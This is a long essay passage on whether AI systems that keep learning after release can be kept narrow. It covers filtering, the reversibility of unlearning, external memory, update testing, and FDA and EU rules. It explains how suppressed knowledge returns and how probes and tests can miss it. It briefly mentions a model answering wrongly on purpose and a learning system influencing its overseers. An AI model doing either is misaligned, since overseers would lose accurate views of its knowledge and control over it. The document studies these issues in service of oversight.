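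Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, say that recovering the lost knowledge takes 305 million tokens and less than 100 dollars of computing. That was the largest number of tokens O'Brien and colleagues tried, so full recovery may take more. They concede that it is a small amount in absolute terms, and expect good text on the subject to be harder to obtain than computing. The makers of the benchmark had put the cost of their datasets and tests at over 200,000 dollars.

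Users of a system that learns from live data may supply the text without anyone setting out to collect it. Suppose a coding assistant trains on 2 billion tokens every five hours, in line with the billions that Cursor reports, and one token in a thousand concerns a subject its developers left out. It would receive 2 million relevant tokens per cycle and pass 305 million in about 32 days. But scattered remarks by programmers probably teach less than research papers do. And if the assistant is rewarded only for edits that users keep, and not for predicting what users write, it may learn little from most of those tokens.

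Developers can make a missing subject harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

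| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then knowledge suppressed after training | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
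| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, suppression during training multiplied the required amount by about 20. It also reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

The 100,000 tokens for filtering alone, roughly the length of a novel, is far below O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical prose, which depends partly on vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. A model that keeps learning would probably pick up the style of a new subject long before it could answer questions about it.

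Maiwald and colleagues studied models closer to the specialised systems that the argument from narrowness concerns. They trained models with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of language, and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but about as good on other proteins.

Training on the withheld sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost less than 80 dollars in computing. Models with 35 million parameters or fewer had already recovered when the researchers first checked. Specialised systems are often small, so restoring their missing knowledge may take the least computing. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't enough, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the missing data. If a system learns from live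 use, its developer could keep the missing data out by checking each batch before the system trains on it.

### Knowledge removed after training

Most developers start with a model that has already learned the unwanted subject and then try to suppress that knowledge, which is much cheaper than training a new model. One method, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity on that subject so that it no longer resembles the original. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking performed about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

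O'Brien and colleagues continued training filtered models and models with circuit breaking on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores on the missing subject didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Routine updates on harmless live data can therefore bring back suppressed knowledge, even if the data don't cover that subject.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether facts suppressed by unlearning were still in the weights. They retrained models on some of these facts, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first group. For knowledge from the original training, accuracy on these other facts returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The retraining had not supplied these facts, so they must have stayed in the weights.

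A toy model shows how training on a few facts can restore many others. Suppose a network stores 100 facts in 100 separate connections, which all reach the output through one shared gate. The simplest way to make the network fail on every fact is to close the gate and leave the connections unchanged. Later training on ten of the facts reopens the gate, which also restores access to the other 90. If the network had never learned the facts, the connections would be empty, and training on ten facts would fill only ten of them.

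Real networks have no single gate, but Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, reach a similar conclusion. They found that further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a network's existing abilities, so the abilities only appear to have changed. Relevant training later brings them back with few examples.

Other studies find a difference in the same direction but disagree on its size. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred further training steps or fewer consistently undo existing suppression methods. Rathi and Radford measured recovery by how well models predicted medical text. A model trained on token-filtered text needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as their largest model with suppressed knowledge, while one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. So filtering seems to delay the return of facts much more than the return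 of fluency.

### Inferring what the data leave out

A model may also work out a missing fact from others, as Yudkowsky warned. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave a real city a code name and trained a language model only on the distances between it and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer other questions, without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

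Together, the distances identify the city. A city 344 kilometres from London lies on a circle around London. If it is also 878 kilometres from Berlin, it must be at one of the two points where a second circle crosses the first, and a distance of 1,053 kilometres from Madrid shows that it is Paris. So the result doesn't violate the limit from information theory. It shows that ordinary training can combine evidence scattered across examples into a fact that the model can state, even though no single example states it.

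In other experiments, models trained on single coin tosses could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that linked them. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated structures. The model in the city experiment had also already learned where London and Berlin were. A model that had never learned geography could have stored the distances without connecting them to Paris.

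Suppose a factory replaces its inspectors' names with code numbers before training a language model on their notes. If the notes mention that Inspector 4 trained the others and signs off the difficult castings, a model with broad knowledge of workplaces could infer that she is the senior inspector. A model built only for castings would have less background knowledge for interpreting these clues.

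Protein models show a weaker version of the same effect. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model further on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. The average correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and laboratory results still rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This gain equalled 63 per cent of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models before further training. On a separate set of viral tests, the figure was 33 per cent.

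Training on permitted data restored part of what the filter had removed. The unfiltered model gained more from the same training and stayed ahead. When predicting a virus family's sequences, the models relied mostly on data from that family and didn't readily generalise from others. How much a model can rebuild from linked facts therefore depends on the subject. A person's role, habits and working hours are closely linked, so knowledge about operators may be easier to rebuild than knowledge of viral proteins, though none of these experiments tested that.

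### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

Training a model from the beginning on text from its own field can fail, though it would seem the safest way to make the model narrow. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested narrow training on an artificial task in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Some narrow skills built on simpler ones, and a network sometimes had to train on a broad range of tasks to learn the narrow skill at all. Similarly, a model for drafting contracts may need general practice in reading and arithmetic, and perhaps some sense of why people break agreements.

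Cost is another reason to start from a broad model. O'Brien and colleagues did their original training runs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and the resulting models weren't competitive with other open models of their size. A company that wants a legal assistant can download a better general model and adapt it for far less.

A developer could then try to remove what the assistant doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a network, and distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the original. They found that skills often aren't stored in separate parts, so developers can't delete some without affecting others. Pruning could still produce better specialists than distillation.

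If a system keeps learning, a pruned model may be riskier than a distilled one, even if it is the better specialist. A pruned model consists of pieces of the broad model, so it may keep remnants of unwanted knowledge that later updates can revive, just as training on encyclopaedia text undid circuit breaking. Distillation can train a new network from blank weights. Rathi and Radford report that Lee and colleagues (2025) first suppressed a subject in one model and then trained a new model to imitate it. The new model matched one trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, however, that work covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and up to 500 steps of further training on the subject.

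Maiwald and colleagues' protein models avoid most of this problem because they were not derived from a model with broad knowledge. Their inputs are strings of letters that stand for amino acids, so data they receive in that format after deployment couldn't describe a laboratory manager's habits in words. An inspector can see this limit in the design, as with the pricing table.

Another approach is to store the unwanted knowledge in a separate part of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that directs what a model learns from labelled biology text into a reserved set of parameters, which the developers can then remove. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering the training data did. It was also less affected by labelling mistakes, because unlabelled biology text still mostly changed the reserved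 parameters. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this kind of training can produce two versions of a model, one with knowledge of the subject for trusted users and one without it.

Developers might extend this to learning after deployment by keeping the reserved parameters during each update and clearing them before releasing the updated model. If text about operators mostly changed those parameters, clearing them would remove most of what the model had learned about operators from the update. The published experiments cover only a model's original training, so nobody knows whether the separation would survive hundreds of updates. Deleting the reserved parameters once, before the model is first released, probably wouldn't help with later learning, since new knowledge of the subject would have to go into the remaining parameters.

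### A frozen model with a growing store

Filtering the training data affects only a model's weights, so the model can still use information supplied in its input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each of which a non-expert could easily answer after reading a particular research abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in their input. Circuit breaking prevented them from using the abstract, because it interferes with how a model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. But none of the models withstood further training combined with supplied text, and many deployed systems have both.

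The test shows that a model can find an answer in a passage, which requires much less than expertise in the subject. For facts about operators, finding the answer may be enough.

Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, writes a model's behaviour as a probability,

P_θ(d | c)

where θ stands for the weights, c for the input the model receives and d for its decision. A frozen model has a fixed θ, but a system with external memory fills part of c from its store. As the store grows, the same weights can produce decisions that were impossible at release. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about models that developers train without a dangerous ability and then connect to online search.

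The factory's language model could have frozen weights and draft inspection reports from a store of past notes. The store is empty at release, but a year later it holds 5,000 notes with initials and times. Without the store, the model can only guess which inspector approves the most castings on Friday afternoons, so it still passes any test for narrow knowledge that examines only its weights. With the store connected, it can find the answer by counting the notes. The system's knowledge is no longer narrow, although its parameters have not changed.

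Qiu cites work by Shao and colleagues in which performance rose steadily as the store grew. In some cases, a small model with a store outperformed a larger model without one. But adding notes doesn't always add usable knowledge. A system may distort a record when summarising it, be unable to reach it, fail to select it, or supply it to a model that doesn't use it. Better search could therefore make years of old notes usable without adding any records.

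Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that developers can inspect retrieved documents and track their versions. They argue that a deployed assistant has to learn on several timescales, for example to remember a user's preference tomorrow and a changed policy next week, and that not all of this learning should be done by changing the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and connect the model to a restricted database only for trusted users. The factory could similarly store staff notes separately and let the system search them only when it draws up the rota.

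### Checking a model after each update

Abbas and colleagues warn that a model update can silently change behaviour that developers have validated, and recommend reporting this drift for deployed systems. The simplest way to check for changes in knowledge is to repeat the subject tests after every update, with and without the external memory connected.

The tests need a fixed baseline, such as the original release. Suppose developers raise an alarm when a score on the excluded subject rises by more than 3 points, and each update adds 1 point. They would never raise it if they compared each version only with the one before, but would raise it at the fourth update if they compared each version with the original release. The test questions also have to stay out of the live data, because a model that trains on them can pass or fail for the wrong reasons.

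A model that scores at chance level may still know some of the answers. On O'Brien and colleagues' test of 1,076 questions, guessing would give a score between about 22.4 and 27.6 per cent 19 times out of 20. A model that knew 3 per cent of the answers, or about 32 of them, and guessed the rest would average 27.25 per cent, which is inside that range. Knowing 32 facts may not matter much in biology, but it could matter a great deal for operators if one of those facts is when inspectors stop checking.

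A test's format also affects whether it detects knowledge. A developer who had given O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models only the test that scored answers separately would have reported that the models lacked the knowledge.

A probe of a model's internal state can mislead in the opposite direction. Rathi and Radford trained small classifiers on their models' internal states to separate medical tokens from other tokens. The classifiers worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, although the filtered models knew very little medicine. A model's internal state can apparently register that a subject is unfamiliar, which makes that subject easy to tell apart from the rest. The classifiers did worse on the filtered models when they had to separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A probe for knowledge should therefore test distinctions within a subject,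 such as which of two inspectors wrote a note, and not just whether the note is about inspectors.

Developers can also compare the internal activity of two versions without choosing a subject first. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model before and after further training on the same random text and averaged the difference in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers:

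difference = average of (activation after − activation before)

If a model's activations shift in the same direction for a recipe and a weather report after further training, the training probably caused the shift, since the texts have nothing else in common. When Minder and colleagues added this shift to a model's activations, the model produced text resembling the material it had trained on. They also built an AI agent to identify the subject of the further training. With access to these shifts, the agent did significantly better than agents that could only question the model. The experiments covered models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

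This method could reveal a subject that nobody had thought to test, which question sets can't do. But Minder and colleagues trained their models on narrow material, and mixing in ordinary text largely removed the trace. They suspect that the traces come from overfitting, or fitting the training examples too closely. Live data are often mixed, so a few facts about operators in a large stream of code or legal text might leave no readable difference. The method seems better suited to detecting an update that was mostly about one unexpected subject.

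A further test, adapted from Deeb and Roger's experiment, is meant to detect knowledge that is present but suppressed. Suppose the factory lists 40 facts about its inspectors, none of which anyone could guess from the others. It trains a sealed copy of the updated model on 20 of them, then asks it about the other 20, with four possible answers each. A copy that had never learned the facts should get about five right. Guessing would get 12 or more right only about once in a thousand attempts, so chance would be a poor explanation for a score of 12. The factory should run the same test on a copy of the original release to find out whether the knowledge came from live data. It should delete both copies afterwards.

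If the copy got only five right, the factory would have good evidence that the model didn't hold those 20 facts in recoverable form. The test wouldn't show whether the model knew facts missing from the factory's list, or what it could infer from the next batch of notes. Canary tests have the same limitation, since they detect only what someone planted. A capable model might answer wrongly on purpose, a possibility Drexler also allowed for.

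## Frozen systems and pre-approved changes in regulated fields

No regulator makes the factory run these tests on its language model, but makers of medical devices and aircraft have less freedom. Their regulators usually approve one fixed version of a product, and a system that changes itself afterwards no longer matches that version. Regulators have therefore either kept the system frozen or approved its future changes in advance.

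### A plan approved before the changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. In December 2022 Congress added an optional alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, later changes that follow the plan need no further review. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the current edition of August 2025 keeps. The examples below are from the 2024 edition.

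The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the expected frequency of updates. It also specifies whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or copies at different hospitals may diverge. The FDA recommends that the description include only a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

In the modification protocol, the manufacturer describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the passing scores in advance. It has to keep test data separate from training data, and the test data should generally come from different sites.

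The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the original device, then considers what all the changes would do together.

If an update fails its tests for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can then seize it or go to court.

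A plan can also cover updates that software makes without human review, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency suggests that manufacturers limit the range of such updates. In a webinar on the guidance (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025), staff urged manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying.

### A patient monitor changes twice

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors intensive care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, stays within a set margin of the original. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, but if the original sensitivity were 90 per cent and the margin 3 points, the minimum allowed would be 87 per cent.

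The retrained model catches 89.5 per cent of the episodes in the test. If the test contained 1,000 episodes, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 87.6 to 91.4, entirely above the floor. With 300 episodes, the interval would run from about 86.0 to 93.0, and the update would fail even though the model caught the same share. If the larger test also shows a significant fall in false alarms, the manufacturer can release the new version, update the labelling and inform users. At the next update, the manufacturer has to compare the model with both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

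The FDA then imagines a different result. Retraining does not change the false alarm rate or sensitivity, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it starts. To advertise this unplanned ability, the manufacturer must make a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

The regulator learns of this ability only because the manufacturer noticed it and wanted to claim it. The scores covered by the plan had not changed, so a manufacturer that looked only at those would have had no reason to suspect that the model had learned anything.

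In another of the FDA's examples, software finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and the manufacturer uses the same database of images to train it to find collapsed lungs as well. The images already included collapsed lungs, but the old training objective didn't reward finding them. The manufacturer still needs a new submission to add the function.

### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had a change control plan. The agency's radiology panel reviewed 15 of these 28. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025. The agency authorised most of these before it issued final guidance on change control plans.

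*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. Fibresolve is a locked device, meaning that its model stays fixed between updates, so this was periodic retraining that a regulator had approved in advance.

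It is unclear whether any authorised device learns continuously. The 2024 count covers all plans, including those with only manual updates. In 2019 the FDA said that the devices it had authorised until then typically used locked algorithms, and in later guidance it treats automatic updates as an area where it is still gaining experience.

### Aircraft and European law

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which is trained before release and then held fixed, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Regulators already approve aircraft by establishing that a design is safe and then checking that each aircraft conforms to it, and learned AI fits this process. Two aircraft with learning AI could leave the factory identical and behave differently after a year of flying different routes, so approving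 the design would no longer establish how either one behaves.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is stricter for now. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that are trained offline and stay frozen once approved, and excludes online learning. A manufacturer can still use flight data, but only to build a new version for approval.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply its main duties for high-risk systems directly to aircraft, which remain under aviation law. It allows other high-risk systems to keep learning after release, but Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Hospital models are in this kind of feedback loop when they retrain on outcomes that their own alerts have changed. The requirement covers biased outputs, however, and a system can also learn from the loop how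 staff react without its outputs becoming biased.

Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. This exemption works much like the FDA's plan.

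These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Passing every test and knowing more

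The American and European rules on change both cover how well a system performs and what people use it for, so a device could satisfy them while gaining knowledge outside its field. This might happen with the patient monitor even if the manufacturer followed its plan exactly.

Intensive care staff often draw blood through the same line that measures a patient's blood pressure. This disturbs the pressure signal and can set off a false alarm. Training the monitor to give fewer false alarms therefore rewards it for recognising when a nurse is drawing blood. In terms of the four conditions, the data carry the information, the objective rewards learning it, and a neural network can probably represent it. If the model learned to recognise the disturbance, its scores would improve, and the manufacturer would release it as planned. The device would then contain a little information about what its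 operators do.

If nurses differ in how quickly they draw blood or flush the line, the signal also contains hints about who is at the bedside. The model could learn these too, especially where the FDA allows each hospital's copy to change separately. In the agency's example of site-specific retraining, software that recommends ventilator settings adapts at each site to "local experience," which may well include the staff's habits.

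One existing rule does limit knowledge indirectly, because a change to a device's inputs needs a new submission unless the plan covers it. In the FDA's example, a manufacturer that wants its skin lesion software to use a heat-sensing camera has to apply again if the plan mentions only ordinary cameras. A monitor restricted to three signals can't read the staff rota, however often it retrains. The restriction limits what it can learn, much as having only two past prices limited the pricing program, but the monitor could still learn a nurse's technique.

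A rule about knowledge could use the structure of the FDA's plan and add requirements to each part.

| Part of the plan | What it covers now | What a knowledge rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Changes to performance, inputs and use | What the model may learn about staff, and what it may not |
| Protocol, data | Whether the data represent the patients | Removal of details about staff that the task doesn't need |
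| Protocol, testing | Sensitivity, specificity and similar scores | Knowledge tests of the parameters and any external memory, compared with the original release |
| Protocol, updates | Whether and when to return to an earlier version | Removal of the data that taught the unwanted fact, so that the next update doesn't learn it again |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change | What the system, or someone with access to it, could do with the knowledge |

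The hardest entry to write would be the one on what the model may learn. A ban on learning anything about staff would also stop it from recognising a blood draw, and the false alarms would return. The rule would have to let the model learn whether someone is drawing blood but not who that person is.

To test this, the manufacturer could train a knowledge probe to identify, from the model's internal state, which of ten nurses drew the blood. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the probe scores 14 per cent on the original release and 31 per cent on the updated version, over 1,000 blood draws. Chance could explain a difference of two or three points, but not 17, so the update would fail. The manufacturer would compare the update with the original release rather than with guessing because the raw signal may reveal a little about the nurse in any version.

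This test requires a record of which nurse drew each blood sample. The manufacturer would have to collect information about staff to show that the model lacked it, and then keep it out of the training data. A regulator would also have to decide how many such distinctions to test, since each one needs its own labels.

### Certifying a range of updates

A device that updates itself every hour leaves little time to test each version. One alternative is to prove in advance that any update within certain limits will be acceptable. The FDA has suggested boundaries for automatic updates but leaves open what they should look like. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical version of such boundaries.

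They treat a model's parameters as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Around the released model they look for a connected region in which every point meets a stated requirement. Let θ′ be any setting of the parameters in the region T, and let φ be a score for the model's behaviour on an input x with correct answer y, where lower is better. The region is valid if

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T

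The average is over the data to which the requirement applies, and δ is the worst acceptable average. In the experiments, φ was one minus accuracy, so a δ of 0.1 would guarantee accuracy of at least 90 per cent.

For example, a simple patient monitor might have only two parameters, a and b. It multiplies a heart score by a and a pressure score by b, adds the results, and sounds an alarm if the total exceeds 1. In the released version, a and b are both 1. An unstable test patient with heart and pressure scores of 0.8 and 0.6 gets a total of 1.4, and a stable one with scores of 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.7, so the monitor is right about both.

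If a and b each vary between 0.8 and 1.2, the unstable patient's total is at least 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, which still triggers the alarm. The stable patient's total is at most 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, which doesn't. Every setting in this square region therefore gives the correct result for both patients, so nobody has to test the settings one at a time.

Suppose training on new data proposes a = 2.5 and b = 0.9. The stable patient's total would then be 1.27, which would trigger a false alarm. The method moves the proposal to the nearest point in the region, a = 1.2 and b = 0.9, where the total is 0.75. The guarantee holds for any new data and any training method because it depends only on the final parameters.

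A larger region leaves more room to learn. Here both parameters could range from 0.72 to 1.42 without an error on either patient. In a real network the largest region is too hard to compute, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search among simple shapes, such as boxes with a side for each parameter. Their algorithm alternates between enlarging the shape and correcting it when it breaks the requirement. They calculate bounds on the network's outputs across the whole shape. They also account for the chance that a limited sample of test data misrepresents the full range of cases, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability. If a model has learned several tasks, any update must stay within the overlap of the regions for all those tasks.

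They tested the method on recognising handwritten digits and small photographs, classifying hate speech and adapting a model to more languages. They report that it matched or beat the best existing ways of preventing forgetting, which offer no such guarantees. These are research benchmarks, and recognising digits is very different from running a device in a hospital. The guarantee also doesn't cover how well the model learns the new task, so a system that refused every update would satisfy it.

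### Why ignorance is hard to certify

A developer could try to use the same method to certify that a model doesn't know an excluded subject. The score φ would be the model's accuracy on questions about that subject, and δ would be the accuracy of guessing. If the released model passed, every update within the region would pass too.

That certificate would cover only the questions in the test. It would also cover only the model's answers, whereas the experiments on unlearning found facts that remained in the weights after a model had stopped giving them. A proper certificate would need a stronger condition:

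accuracy of g on θ′ ≤ guessing + ε, for every θ′ in T and every probe g

Here g is any method of extracting the fact from the model, and ε is a small allowance. The original requirement fixes one score in advance and varies only the parameters. This one must also hold for every possible probe, including those not yet invented. A developer might meet it for a limited class, such as all simple linear classifiers, but the certificate would not cover more elaborate probes.

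Another difficulty is that the requirement has to be written before the updates happen, when the facts it should exclude may not exist yet. For example, a hospital can't write questions about the habits of a nurse it will hire next year.

The size of the region does limit how much an update can store. Suppose each of a million parameters can take 16 distinguishable values within the region. The parameters can then hold at most 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes, from the live data, whatever those data contain. The pricing program's table set the same kind of limit, but this one is about 18 times larger and would easily hold the working habits of a hospital ward. A smaller region would tighten the limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues want the largest region they can certify, because they want the model to learn, whereas a developer trying to preserve ignorance would want the smallest region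 that still allowed the updates the task needs.

### The case against freezing

All of these rules and methods treat a fixed system as the safe starting point. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, dispute this in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They call the usual practice of training a system and then freezing it "train-then-fix", and argue that it postpones the problem of a changing world without solving it.

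Their argument applies where a system keeps receiving feedback on its performance, such as completed rides or accepted suggestions, and where the world is too complex for it to have learned the best behaviour beforehand. They accept that a fixed system is enough when neither condition holds. For example, a program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn about the game.

Elsewhere, they say, the world changes in four ways after release. The system's own actions alter it, as when recommendations change what people like. Outside conditions shift as seasons change, markets move and hardware wears out. The people in charge change their goals or tighten safety constraints. Situations also arise that were not in any training set.

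One example from transport is the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021 it began matching drivers to riders with a system that updates its estimates from the results of each match. Every match moves a driver to a new place, which changes the matches possible next. Lyft first tested the system in switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems in the same market. It reported millions of additional rides a year and more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Lyft's researchers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

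The other main example is Cursor's Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor reported that a version trained on users' reactions made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

Both sets of figures come from the companies. They are good evidence that live data improve a system, but weaker evidence against freezing systems the way regulators do. Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a new Tab model and collect data on it, so Tab, like Composer, is a series of fixed versions. Settling the dispute would require comparing a system that learns continuously with one that its makers retrain every few months under a plan. The difference could be small where conditions change slowly, as they may for an X-ray classifier, and larger for Lyft, whose market can change within an evening.

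Behdin and colleagues' first kind of change, a system's influence on its surroundings, is also the one that the AI Act treats as a hazard. They see it as a reason to keep learning, because a fixed system can't respond to the effects of its own actions. The recommender simulations are a reason for caution, since a system that learns from those effects can also learn to produce them. Whether continued learning helps or harms therefore depends partly on whether the system influences roads and prices or the judgement of the people who oversee it.

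### Frozen networks with a memory of skills

A robot in a collapsed building can't wait for a new version. It may have no connection to a data centre, and the rubble may look unlike anything in its training. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) propose keeping such a machine's networks frozen and letting it store new skills in a separate memory. Most of the authors work at Skylark Labs, a company that develops such systems for defence, mining and public safety.

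Three frozen modules do the general work. The first turns sensor data into a three-dimensional picture of the scene, the second breaks a task into skills and judges whether each succeeded, and the third carries out the movements. The memory holds "competence capsules", each of which records one skill and the situation that calls for it. When the robot needs a skill, it finds the closest capsule and adjusts the stored movement to fit the current scene.

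Suppose the robot knows how to pick up a crate and meets one farther away than any it has seen. Its confidence is low and the nearest capsule isn't a close match, but the adjusted movement works. The robot then saves the attempt as a new capsule, in one step and without changing its networks. No person labels or approves it. The memory has a fixed size, so the robot merges similar capsules and lets others decay. It can extend skills it already has, but can't learn an unrelated one.

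In Singh and colleagues' tests, saving new cases raised the success rate on a series of varied tasks from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent. In simulation, performance on earlier tasks fell by 0.5 points after the system learned later ones, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. The company trained the system and the main systems it was compared with on the company's own dataset of more than 2.6 million recorded movements, and no independent group has reported replicating the results.

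With regard to knowledge narrowness, this design is attractive because it keeps everything the machine learns in the field in one place. An inspector could list the capsules, see which were new, and remove any that seemed unsuitable. Removing all the capsules added in the field would restore the released system exactly, since its networks never changed. The inspector could confirm this by repeating the original tests.

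Reading a capsule is harder than listing it, because it contains geometry and movements rather than sentences. Suppose the robot learns to hand tools to a technician who always stands on its left and reaches out at shoulder height. The capsule would be labelled as a way of passing a tool, but its numbers would also describe that technician's position and reach. An inspector who checked only the label would miss this. A knowledge probe could help by testing whether the stored numbers identify which technician was present.

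Merging makes removal less precise. If the robot combines five handovers to two technicians into one capsule, an inspector can no longer delete what came from one handover without losing the rest. Decay can erase evidence, since a capsule that shaped the robot's behaviour in March may be gone when someone investigates in June. The operators could address both problems by keeping a dated copy of each capsule as the robot first wrote it. They could then rebuild the memory without the unwanted records, but the copies would be a growing store of information about staff, and the robot could not be allowed access to them.

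Operators could also hold new capsules in quarantine until someone approved them. This would turn learning in the field back into something close to periodic retraining, and would limit the robot most in the places it was designed for, where nobody can reach it. As a compromise, the robot could use a new capsule for the rest of a mission and then delete it unless a person accepted it.

The frozen modules also need checking. The one that judges outcomes is a vision-language model. Such models usually start with broad knowledge of people and may infer more from a set of capsules than any single capsule contains. Clearing the memory removes the records but does not remove this ability.

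It is also unclear how the rules on updates would treat such a machine. The FDA defines continuous learning as automatic modification of the AI model. A manufacturer could argue that adding a record to a memory leaves the model unmodified, just as the Oxford group excludes memory from continual learning. A regulator that accepted this argument would treat a system that learns every day as frozen. To prevent that, a rule would have to cover anything stored after release that can change what the system does.
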